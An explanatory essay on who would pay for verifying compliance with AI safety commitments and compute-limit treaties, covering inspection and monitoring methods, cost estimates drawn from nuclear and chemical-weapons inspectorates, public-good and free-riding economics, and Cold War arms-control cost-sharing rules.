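# Who pays for verifying compliance with shared AI safety commitments

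## What verification is, and what it means to pay for it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and a small group of companies, the frontier developers, build nearly all of them. In recent years these companies and several governments have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, hold back any model that proves too dangerous, and let outsiders examine the safety work. Some researchers and politicians want states to go further and sign binding agreements that limit how large new models may become. Either kind of promise is worth more to the other parties if somebody can check it. Checking takes inspectors, instruments and expert time, and nobody has yet settled who should pay for them. Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, conceded in a September 2026 blog post that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (quoted in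 CNBC, 2026).

### A visit to a data centre

Suppose twenty states agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Training, the long calculation that produces a model, can run on the same chips in the same data centre as inference, which is running a finished model to answer its users. A state could therefore cheat by passing off a forbidden training run as inference. The states set up an agency, and one of its inspectors arrives at a data centre whose operator has declared that its chips do only inference. This is a realistic claim to test, and Amodo, a hardware firm that is building a pilot verification system and so has a stake in the idea, gives it as the first example in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026).

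The visit is an inspection, in which people entitled to examine a site go there and examine it. An inspection alone proves little, because a training run could begin the day after the inspector leaves. The agency therefore also needs monitoring, the continuing collection of information between visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes two suitable instruments, power meters that detect tampering and monitors on the connections between chips. These can report remotely how much energy the chips use and how they communicate over time. Neither reveals the computation, which protects the operator's secrets but also means that an odd reading only gives the agency a reason to investigate further.

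Verification may involve an audit, in which an outsider uses non-public information to compare a company's safety claims and practices with a standard. For the data centre, the auditor might compare the developer's training logs and chip purchases with what it declared. An audit examines the organisation, while an inspection examines a site and would miss much of what matters about AI safety, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised to run.

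Verification includes all of this work, but somebody must also weigh the readings, the visit and the documents and decide whether the limit has held. The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines it more broadly, as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For questions of money, it is more useful to define verification narrowly, as gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment, because the cost lies in that work.

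Enforcement starts once the agency has found a violation. The other states might fine the operator, cut off its supply of chips or suspend some right under the agreement. Verification and enforcement can also happen in one step. In one scheme that the Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before it grants access. A developer without a valid notice gets no chips. But states would pay for verification every year, even when everybody complies, and for most enforcement only after a breach.

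### Three questions inside one

"Who pays for the inspector?" can mean at least three things: who ultimately bears the cost, who hands over the money, and who has the power to choose and dismiss the verifier. Economists call the first incidence and routinely distinguish it from the second, because the party that writes the cheque often recovers the money from someone else.

The party that hands over the money for verification, the people who bear the cost, and the body that controls the auditors can all be different. In a hypothetical case, a parliament charges each frontier developer a levy of $10 million a year, and a public agency spends the revenue on auditors whom only it can appoint or replace. A developer pays the levy, then recovers $6 million from customers by raising its subscription prices a little. The other $4 million comes out of profits. Customers therefore bear most of the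 cost and shareholders bear the rest, though neither group has any say in who carries out the audit. The split depends on competition. If every rival pays the same levy, all of them can raise prices together, but if rivals abroad pay nothing, a price rise drives customers away and shareholders bear more of the cost.

If the developer instead hires the auditor itself for the same $10 million, the same company still pays, and customers and shareholders may well bear the cost in the same proportions. But an auditor who writes an unwelcome report can now lose next year's contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC: "Is my business going to dry up?" Public money alone does not remove that worry. If the government refunded the developer's audit fee out of taxes but still let the developer pick the firm, taxpayers would bear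 the cost and the auditor would still need to please the developer.

| Arrangement | Who hands over the money | Who finally bears the cost | Who chooses and can dismiss the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, with public appointment | The developer | Customers and shareholders | A public agency |
| Direct contract | The developer | Customers and shareholders | The developer |
| Tax refund of the audit fee | The developer, then the treasury | Taxpayers | The developer |
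| International inspection agency | Member governments | Mostly their taxpayers | The agency, under its members' control |

Arguments about AI audits often confuse who should bear the cost with who can dismiss the auditor. Some people say AI companies should pay because they create the risk. Others reply that auditors go easy on whoever pays them, but their concern is the payer's power to dismiss the auditor. Both can be right, and one way to satisfy both is to charge the companies a levy and have a public body appoint the auditors.

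In the running example, the international agency chooses its own inspectors, so no single state can dismiss one over an awkward finding. But a state that supplies a large share of the agency's budget can threaten to withhold its contribution, and so regain some of the power that the rules took away. Some verification costs don't appear in any public budget. When a chip-rental company has to check notices before it grants access, its own staff do the verifying, and the company probably passes the expense on in its prices. The UN Scientific Advisory Board compares this with airlines that must check passenger lists and banks that must verify their customers' identities.

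### What governments and companies have promised so far

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, and others had joined by February 2025. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which it would treat a risk as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risks below those thresholds.

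That last promise is strong, but the company that made it also judges whether it has kept it. Under the full text of the Seoul commitments, reproduced in the document archive AGORA (2024), companies should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they stick to their frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The commitments don't provide for an outside verifier or for money to fund one. The closest they come to a budget is an undertaking to assign "sufficient resources" to companies' internal accountability.

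The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, goes further on verification. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) printed much of its wording. The companies commit themselves to four layers of control:

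- internal controls that track what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

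The outside auditor is the real advance on Seoul, but it assesses only whether a company's own controls work as the company intended, not whether the company has stayed within a limit it shares with its rivals. The companies promise to meet and develop common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or review safety work, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports include.

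The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. It has no provision for funding, and CNBC listed how to pay the outside evaluators among the unanswered questions. In practice, each company can therefore choose, pay and replace its own auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been making their own arrangements with evaluators.

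So far, governments have mainly talked to each other. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both a day later in almost the same words, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry added that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already held a first session. The quoted statements contain nothing on verification or funding. An incident channel gives each side only the information that the other chooses to send.

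There were more announcements in November, but little text. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared methods would help a future inspector, since both sides would have some idea of what a competent test looks like, but they would not let either government test the other's models.

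After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said on 20 November that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the same day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. This commitment is more definite, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A commitment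 needs a text and someone to monitor it before there is a verification budget to divide.

A wider agreement does not look close either. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the end of November 2026, no treaty limiting frontier AI was in force. Some states and the European Union have laws that relate to outside evaluation, but these govern companies' obligations to public authorities and give no country the right to inspect another's data centres.

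The inspector in the data centre is therefore hypothetical, and the cost-sharing rules of arms-control bodies and other treaty organisations are precedents for AI that bind nobody in the field. These precedents are useful because they show what governments have agreed to pay and whether they paid it. The main reason they fit AI imperfectly is that arms inspectors have mostly examined state property, whereas much of what an AI inspector would want to see belongs to private companies, which have revenues that a treaty could draw on.

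Such a bill could be divided under any of four principles. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a risk pays to control it, so the bill for the data centre would go to the developer or to the state that hosts it. Under the public-good principle, every country contributes, because a limit on dangerous training runs protects them all, including those that paid nothing. Under the ability-to-pay principle, contributions rise with the payer's income or wealth, whatever its part in creating the risk. Under the benefit principle, they rise with what the payer gains from the arrangement, so a state with more to fear from a rival's secret training run would pay more for inspections.

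## What verifying AI commitments would cost

An agency that inspects data centres must pay for equipment and facilities as well as its inspectors' salaries and travel. Engineers first have to develop instruments that can distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary use, and factories have to make them. Somebody must then install the instruments, run a secure site for analysing what they record, and supply computing power for the checks. The data centre's operator also has costs, because its staff must escort the inspectors, its chips may stand idle during a visit, and it has to protect its secrets.

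| Cost | One-off part | Recurring part |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate's staff | Recruitment and training | Salaries, travel, analysis of records |
| Verification hardware | Manufacture and installation | Repairs, and new devices for new generations of chips |
| Secure facilities | Construction, and examination by every party | Guards, electricity, upkeep |
| Research | Development of the first working instruments | Attempts to defeat them, and updates as AI methods change |
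| Computing power for tests | Purchase of chips for checking | Electricity, or rent for the chips |
| The inspected party's own costs | Changes to buildings, networks and software | Staff time, interrupted work, protection of secrets |

### What inspectors would install and examine

Inspectors could start before most of the verification equipment exists. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe visits in which inspectors count a data centre's chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. They also propose joint monitoring of the entrances, so that nobody can remove a chip unnoticed. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. They argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready, which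 shifts spending from research to staff.

The budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, suggests that an established inspectorate spends most of its money on staff, a cost that recurs every year. Staff account for 74 per cent of the agency's operational budget for 2026, and travel and equipment for about 4 per cent each, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Those shares cover the whole agency, including its work on energy and medicine, so the shares for inspections alone may differ.

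Some of that work is cheap. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and finds that a database of public information would be among the easiest to replicate for AI. IAEA analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day maintaining theirs, and independent researchers could build one for AI without any state's consent. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be much harder to get, because it requires a central body with the power to demand one.

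The technical equipment is more expensive to start. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three need hardware:

- Security features inside the chips would log traces of what each chip does. Some chips already have such features, but states may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.
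- Network taps would copy the data that passes between chips, and analysts would compare it with what the operator declared. Engineers could add taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.
- Sensors such as power meters would help to estimate how much computing a data centre has done. Somebody must manufacture and install them, and the analysis probably needs separate computers that both sides trust.

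Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so states could pay for one or for several. Extra layers add to the cost but give some protection if one fails.

The cost depends as much on the number of devices as on their design. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, the world probably had a few million high-performance AI chips, and they expected mass-producing the sensors to take many months or a couple of years. At an assumed price of $500 each, devices for two million chips would cost $1 billion before installation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design, still schematic, that would need far fewer devices. It records traffic at a gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world, instead of attaching a device to every chip or server.

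Secure facilities are a separate expense. Suppose the operator in the running example hands over a log of everything its chips did. To test the log, the agency would repeat part of the work and compare the results, but it would need the operator's code and model, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore propose combining verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a "mutually verified data center", which all sides have examined and which can run the check without revealing the secrets. They think such a scheme could verify rules on data centres within a few years, given serious effort and "major investments". Scher and Thiergart estimate that a trusted data centre would take one to six years. Part of the security might come from staff who live with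 limited outside contact, and their wages would continue long after construction ended.

Most of this requires research first. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining technical problems for a mechanism of medium feasibility in a year. If we assume an expert costs $400,000 a year with equipment and overheads, the research would cost less than $80 million per mechanism. That may well be too low. Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of their estimates, and they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also expect many mechanisms to need thousands of people to put them into practice.

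Most of the development cost is one-off, but some would recur with new chips and training methods. Baker and colleagues also want independent teams to attack the instruments before states rely on them, and a careful agency would repeat those attacks. Harack and colleagues argue that research now would reduce the cost of later agreements, so governments have a reason to spend before signing a treaty.

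The inspected party would also bear costs. Under one of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, the operator would store everything needed to reproduce a training run, including its data, settings and saved versions of the model. Under another, it would slow the connections between groups of chips so that the groups could still answer users but could not efficiently train a large model together. The operator could then no longer use its expensive chips as it liked. An inspection that costs the agency little could also cost the operator a lot if it leaves chips idle. If a data centre costs $10 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, each day of complete stoppage wastes about $5.5 million.

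### Estimates from existing inspectorates

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) reviews the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimates that a body that enforces AI standards would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million a year. This is the best-known overall estimate, but it dates from October 2024, before most of the technical proposals and much of the industry's growth.

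Curl sorted the 20 organisations into six groups by function, listed their recent annual budgets, and gave a budget range for an AI organisation with each function. A body that builds scientific consensus would cost about $5 million to $50 million, and a joint research programme $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures come from analogy with existing organisations, not from multiplying the number of data centres by the frequency and price of inspections. The top of each range is ten times the bottom, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

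Curl calls existing budgets "imperfect proxies" because few countries build nuclear weapons, whereas many companies, research organisations and governments develop AI models. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would cover about 40 companies, which would reduce the work but might protect those companies from new competitors. He also thinks political resistance would obstruct an international agency more than lack of money would, because a state that can set standards and control exports with a few allies has little reason to defer to one.

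Another weakness of the method is that a budget records what governments agreed to pay, which may differ a good deal from what the work costs. In Curl's figures for 2024, for example, Britain's AI Safety Institute had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million), while the American one had $10 million. The British institute did more, including awarding research grants, but risk doesn't explain a thirteenfold difference, because both countries faced the same models.

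Curl also estimates that audits would cost roughly $10 million a year, assuming about $200,000 for each of some 45 companies. He cites the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which put AI audits at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The total is 2 to 20 per cent of what he estimates the whole body would cost. About $200,000 could pay for comparing a company's documents with a standard, but not for instruments in its data centres.

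The two closest precedents are the safeguards department of the IAEA, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The figures below come from the IAEA's budget, its summary of safeguards work in 2024, and the budget the OPCW (2025) adopted for 2026 and 2027. The averages are simple divisions of these figures.

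| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Verification budget, 2026 | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
| Budget of the organisation, 2026 | €442.1 million (regular budget) | €82.9 million |
| Share for verification | 39% | 40% |
| Volume of work | Over 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites (2024) | 210 industry inspections (approved for 2026) |
| Average cost | About €132,000 per site | About €158,000 per inspection |

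The averages don't show which inspectorate is more efficient, because the IAEA may visit one site several times a year, and the OPCW's verification budget also covers checks on chemical weapons and the plants that made them. But they do help put Curl's range in context. The IAEA draws up its budget at one dollar to the euro, and at that rate its verification programme falls well within the range. The OPCW's programme falls below the range unless its whole budget is counted, which is probably the better comparison for a new AI body with no existing headquarters to rely on.

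The average cost of an inspection also overstates the cost of adding one, because much of an inspectorate's cost is fixed. It has to employ experts and maintain equipment whether or not they travel. For 2027 the OPCW approved 241 industry inspections, 31 more than for 2026, and its verification budget rises by just under €1 million. The increase is about €31,000 per additional inspection, a fifth of the average, although other items in the budget may also have changed. India's *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement on the draft budget, objected to the lower number for 2026 and argued that the OPCW could afford all 241 inspections without increasing its total budget.

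The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear verification is smaller than what the agency thinks it needs. Its plans for 2026 include another €51 million of work and equipment that the regular budget does not fund, for which it must seek extra contributions. Including that work, the programme would cost €223.7 million. Member states had insisted on a budget with no increase, even for inflation. The EU (2026) warned the agency's budget committee that a run of such budgets amounts to "real cuts", and that safeguards will probably need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows. A budget for an AI agency based on the IAEA's regular budget would have the same shortfall.

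### What would raise or lower the bill

The cost probably depends most on the number of sites, which depends on the capacity threshold the treaty sets. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. If an AI inspectorate spent the IAEA's average of €132,000 on each, it would need €66 million a year. A threshold of 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 of the chips common in 2024, could cover thousands or even tens of thousands of data centres. Inspecting ten thousand at the same average would cost €1.3 billion a year, well above Curl's range. These totals are only illustrations, because many of the sites do no AI work and a data centre may cost a different amount to inspect than a nuclear plant.

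Inspectors would have fewer sites to cover for now because frontier AI development is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that only a few companies have the computing power it requires. A treaty might make development less concentrated, because a state that wanted to cheat could spread a training run over many small data centres. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small sites too.

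More intrusive verification can raise some costs and lower others. Researchers writing for Uppsala University (2026) list the choices that make a verification system stronger or weaker: the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether the parties or an independent body inspects, and whether visits happen automatically or on request. Deeper access costs the operator more in staff time and security, but it can save the agency money because inspectors who are allowed to open a server and read its records have less need for instruments that infer the same facts from outside.

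An international agency would probably use more instruments and make fewer visits than states that inspect each other. In a separate study of past arms-control agreements, researchers at Uppsala University found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of such states. The IAEA has cameras and seals that work around the clock, and the body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. For AI, the researchers suggest continuous monitoring of computing power, with site visits as a backup. This would shift spending towards the start of the agreement, when governments have seen few benefits from it.

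The cost of testing depends largely on how many violations the parties are willing to miss. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report describes the basic method, in which data centres log what their chips do and a verifier repeats a fraction of the work on trusted machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes choosing that fraction at random from records the operator has already committed to, so that the operator cannot alter them after learning which ones the verifier wants.

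Suppose that a verifier can always expose a false record by repeating the recorded computation. The operator's records are divided into equal segments, and a forbidden training run occupies *k* of them. If the verifier checks each segment with probability *p*, its chance of missing the whole run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a run of 100 segments, checking 3 per cent of all records gives about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and checking 4.5 per cent gives 99 per cent. For a run of only 10 segments, the verifier must check 26 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance. Greater certainty of catching large violations therefore adds fairly little to the cost of verification, but the cost rises quickly if the verifier must also catch small ones.

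Repeating 3 per cent of work that used $1 billion of computing would cost about $30 million at the same prices. The evaluator METR used $400,000 of computing credits in a single investigation, without trying to reproduce a training run. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* also has several different trusted machines repeat the same calculation in case one is compromised, and each repetition adds to the cost. Sampling can also save on equipment. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the proposal concedes that capturing all the traffic between data centres would be expensive, and suggests taking random samples from the fibre-optic links instead.

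Chips designed for verification would lower most of these costs. If inspectors could confirm each chip's location and past use from the chip itself, they would have less to count and fewer devices to attach. But a determined government may be able to defeat the security in today's chips, and new designs take years to make up a large share of the world's computing power. Scher and Thiergart think a more promising option in the near term is a secure processor, housed in a case that detects tampering, that inspectors could attach to existing chips. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Until such hardware works, verification would require more inspectors with more access.

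### A small bill that still needs a payer

Even the high estimates are small compared with the industry's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The top of Curl's range, $500 million a year, equals about six hours of that spending, though not all of it goes on AI. Adding the illustrative $1 billion for monitoring devices would bring the first year's total to $1.5 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the four companies' planned spending.

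There is enough money to pay for verification, but most of it belongs to the shareholders of a few American companies, and international agencies normally bill governments. A government that hosts no large data centres may ask why it should contribute at all. The companies may answer that they already bear the cost of idle chips and escorting inspectors, and the size of the bill gives neither side a reason to concede.

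Governments also fall behind on bills they could easily afford. The EU told the IAEA's members that €124.2 million in regular contributions remained unpaid, nearly a third of what the agency had assessed for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented. The OPCW's whole verification programme for 2026 costs about as much as those four technology companies planned to spend every half hour, yet 32 member states were in arrears when the organisation adopted its budget.

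## Verification as a public good, and the problem of free riding

A government that doesn't pay its share of an inspectorate's budget still benefits from the inspections. Economists call this free riding, and any public good creates an incentive for it. AI verification is only partly a public good, although the case for charging every country for it depends on the assumption that it is one.

### What kind of good verification is

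A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep others from benefiting. Economists usually call something a public good only if it has both properties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. National defence is the standard example, because an army that protects one resident of a city protects the neighbours just as well and cannot exclude them. Food has neither property, so it is a private good. Economists call a film in a cinema a club good, because it is non-rival until the seats run out, but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket.

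The most valuable benefit of verification is probably deterrence, which is a pure public good. If a government abandons a forbidden training run because it expects inspectors to discover it, every country the model might have endangered is safer, including countries that paid nothing for verification and never read an inspection report.

A published finding is close to a pure public good, because anyone can read it and reading does not use it up. But an agency may publish its verdict and keep the evidence confidential to protect a company's secrets. Governments that have seen the evidence then get more from the finding than those that must take it on trust. A secret finding shared among allies is a club good, because the government that holds it can give it to five allies as easily as to one and can exclude others.

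When one rival inspects another, much of the benefit is private, but the inspection can also produce a public good. American inspectors at a Chinese data centre would get answers to the questions that worry Washington, and would probably learn things they did not want to share. A third country might not believe the American findings anyway, but it would still benefit if the prospect of inspection kept China within the limit.

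| What verification produces | Can others be kept out? | Does sharing use it up? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence of violations | No | No | Public |
| A published finding | Not after publication | No | Close to public |
| A secret finding shared among allies | Yes | No | Club |
| One rival's knowledge of another | Yes | Partly, since secrets lose value when they spread | Largely private |
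| A day of an inspector's time | Yes | Yes | Private |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether a good is public depends on law and technology as well as on the good itself. Anyone could once receive radio broadcasts, for example, but broadcasters can now encrypt them. Governments that draft an AI treaty can therefore choose, to some extent, whether verification findings are a public good. Showing the findings only to members that have paid would raise money and make free riding less attractive. But it would save almost nothing, since sharing a finding with one more government costs very little, and it would weaken the agreement, because a government that cannot see whether its rivals comply has less reason to comply itself.

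### Why a worthwhile inspectorate may go unfunded

Suppose an inspectorate costs $100 million a year. It is worth $60 million a year to state A, $50 million to state B and $30 million to state C, measured by the most each government would pay for it. None would pay for it alone, since even A would lose $40 million. Together they would get $140 million of benefit for $100 million, a net gain of $40 million.

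Each state would still prefer the others to pay. Together, A and B value the inspectorate at $110 million, so they could fund it without C. C may therefore refuse to contribute, hoping to get $30 million of protection for free. If A and B paid the full cost, their joint gain would be only $10 million. Each of them can also hold out for a smaller share, and if both hold out too long, the inspectorate won't be funded at all.

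An equal division would not help, because each state would pay $33.3 million and C would lose $3.3 million by joining. If the states paid in proportion to what they gain, A would owe $42.9 million, B $35.7 million and C $21.4 million, and all three would come out ahead. But only the governments know what verification is worth to them, and under this rule a government that reports a higher value pays more. If each claimed half the true figure, the claims would total $70 million, less than the $100 million cost, and the inspectorate would appear not to be worth funding even though all three want it.

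Conditional pledges can reduce free riding. If every pledge lapses unless the total reaches $100 million, a state that cuts its share risks losing the whole inspectorate. Treaties that take effect only after certain states have joined work similarly. Such conditions may get an inspectorate founded, but states will be tempted to free ride again in the next year's budget, when the inspectors are already at work and a missing contribution is less likely to shut them down.

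If the inspectorate is instead worth $120 million to A, A can pay the whole bill and still gain $20 million, while B and C get $50 million and $30 million of benefit free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", according to reading notes on his work at adambrown.info. A may pay for everyone, or it may bargain by threatening to walk away. B and C know that A would lose $20 million by carrying out the threat. But they value the inspectorate at only $80 million between them and could not replace A, so they would have to contribute if they believed the threat.

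A more basic objection to charging every government is that some may not want this public good, and none can opt out of it. A government that expects AI to make its country rich may regard a limit on training as a harm, and verification makes that limit more effective. If C in the original example valued the inspectorate at minus $30 million, the total value would be $80 million, less than the cost. The public-good argument for a universal charge therefore holds only to the extent that governments accept that the underlying limit is worth having.

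### Why large states tend to pay more than their share

So far the inspectorate has been all or nothing, but governments also have to choose how many inspections to buy. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the general rule for public goods. The parties should keep buying until one more unit is worth, to all of them together, exactly what it costs:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first party, meaning the amount it would pay for one more inspection, and MC is the marginal cost of that inspection. The benefits are added because every party uses the same inspection. UC Santa Barbara's lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for two people, Cecil and Dorothy, choosing the size of a flat. The extra space costs money once, and both enjoy it.

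A government that acts alone weighs the cost of verification against its own benefit and ignores everyone else's. It stops buying when its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, even though the group would still gain from more. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) uses this gap to explain how allies share military burdens, with two imaginary allies called Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In an invented example where the same two allies buy inspections, each inspection costs $90,000 and is worth less than the one before, and Little Atlantis always values an inspection at half as much as Big Atlantis does.

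| Inspections already bought | Value of one more to Big Atlantis | Value of one more to Little Atlantis | Value to both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $180,000 | $90,000 | $270,000 | $90,000 |
| 110 | $90,000 | $45,000 | $135,000 | $90,000 |
| 140 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Little Atlantis would buy 20 inspections on its own, and Big Atlantis would buy 110. Once Big Atlantis has bought its 110, another is worth only $45,000 to Little Atlantis, which therefore buys none. Big Atlantis pays the whole bill, although Little Atlantis gets a third of the benefit. Together they also get 30 fewer inspections than the 140 that would satisfy Samuelson's condition. Olson and Zeckhauser added that the division of costs is less extreme in practice, because a country that has already spent heavily finds each further dollar harder to spare. Olson's later encyclopedia entry, "Collective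 action" (2008), describes the pattern as the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Their remedy was to share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefit. If Big Atlantis paid $60,000 of every inspection and Little Atlantis $30,000, both would want exactly 140 inspections. But Little Atlantis would resist, because it would pay $4.2 million for only modestly more than the 110 inspections it had been getting free. If the two shared only the cost of the last 30 inspections, both would gain. Big Atlantis would pay $1.8 million for a benefit of $2.25 million, and Little Atlantis would pay $900,000 for a benefit of $1.125 million.

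Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO. Among 14 members in 1964, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of national income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated). The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The pattern was reversed for NATO's shared pipelines and depots, whose costs the members divided by negotiated percentages. The 1960 figures imply that the United States had about 63 per cent of the members' combined income and 74 per cent of their military spending, but paid only 37 per cent of the cost of these shared facilities.

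The comparison suggests that the payment rule matters, but it does not isolate the rule's effect. The shared facilities were all in continental Europe, and the host countries eventually owned them, so many of the smaller members had other reasons to pay. The sample of fourteen countries is also small. Portugal had one of the smallest economies in the alliance and spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence, but it was fighting to keep Angola, which had little to do with NATO.

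Critics have questioned whether the large allies were victims of free riding. E-International Relations summarises their objections: a dominant ally gains influence over the others, a country with a large arms industry gets some of its spending back, and armies serve national purposes as well as common ones. A state that paid for most AI inspections would benefit in similar ways. It would probably expect a say in where the inspectors went, and its instrument makers might win the contracts. Such benefits encourage a large payer to contribute, but they also make other states trust the results less.

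Wealth is only one reason a state might value verification highly. Olson and Zeckhauser argue that if two allies are equally rich and one fears the common threat more, the fearful one pays more than its share. They also conclude that some suspicion among allies can be useful, because countries that distrust each other buy more protection for themselves. The United States and China may therefore each pay for checks on the other even if neither would pay much for a common inspectorate.

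### When each side pays for its own checking

In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other directly. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaty of 1991, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, each side sent its own citizens as inspectors, so there was no common agency to fund. The two governments still had to decide who would pay for the inspectors' flights, lodging and meals, and they set out the rules in detail. The main START rules are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

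| Cost under START | Who paid |
|---|---|
| Meals, lodging, work space and transport for inspectors on short visits | The host |
| Parking and guarding the visitors' aircraft | The host |
| Fuel and technical services for the aircraft | The visiting side |
| Lodging, work space and utilities for monitors stationed at a site | The visiting side |
| Flights that took those monitors and their supplies to the site | The visiting side |
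| Vehicles for the monitors' local travel | The host |
| Travel, meals and lodging abroad for the host's aircrew escorts, who boarded some of the visitors' planes before they entered its airspace | The visiting side |

The INF rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, were similar. The visiting side paid for all the living costs of inspectors stationed at a missile plant and for the concrete, trenches and telephone lines their equipment needed. For short visits, the host had to provide meals, lodging and transport, though the clause has no explicit rule on who ultimately paid for them.

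The distinction between short visits and permanent posts makes sense. Both sides made short visits, so the hosts' costs partly cancelled out. A permanent team was more expensive, and charging the side that sent it probably discouraged that side from making it larger than necessary. The host also supplied escorts for the inspectors. The escorts' wages are not among the items the two sides billed each other for under START.

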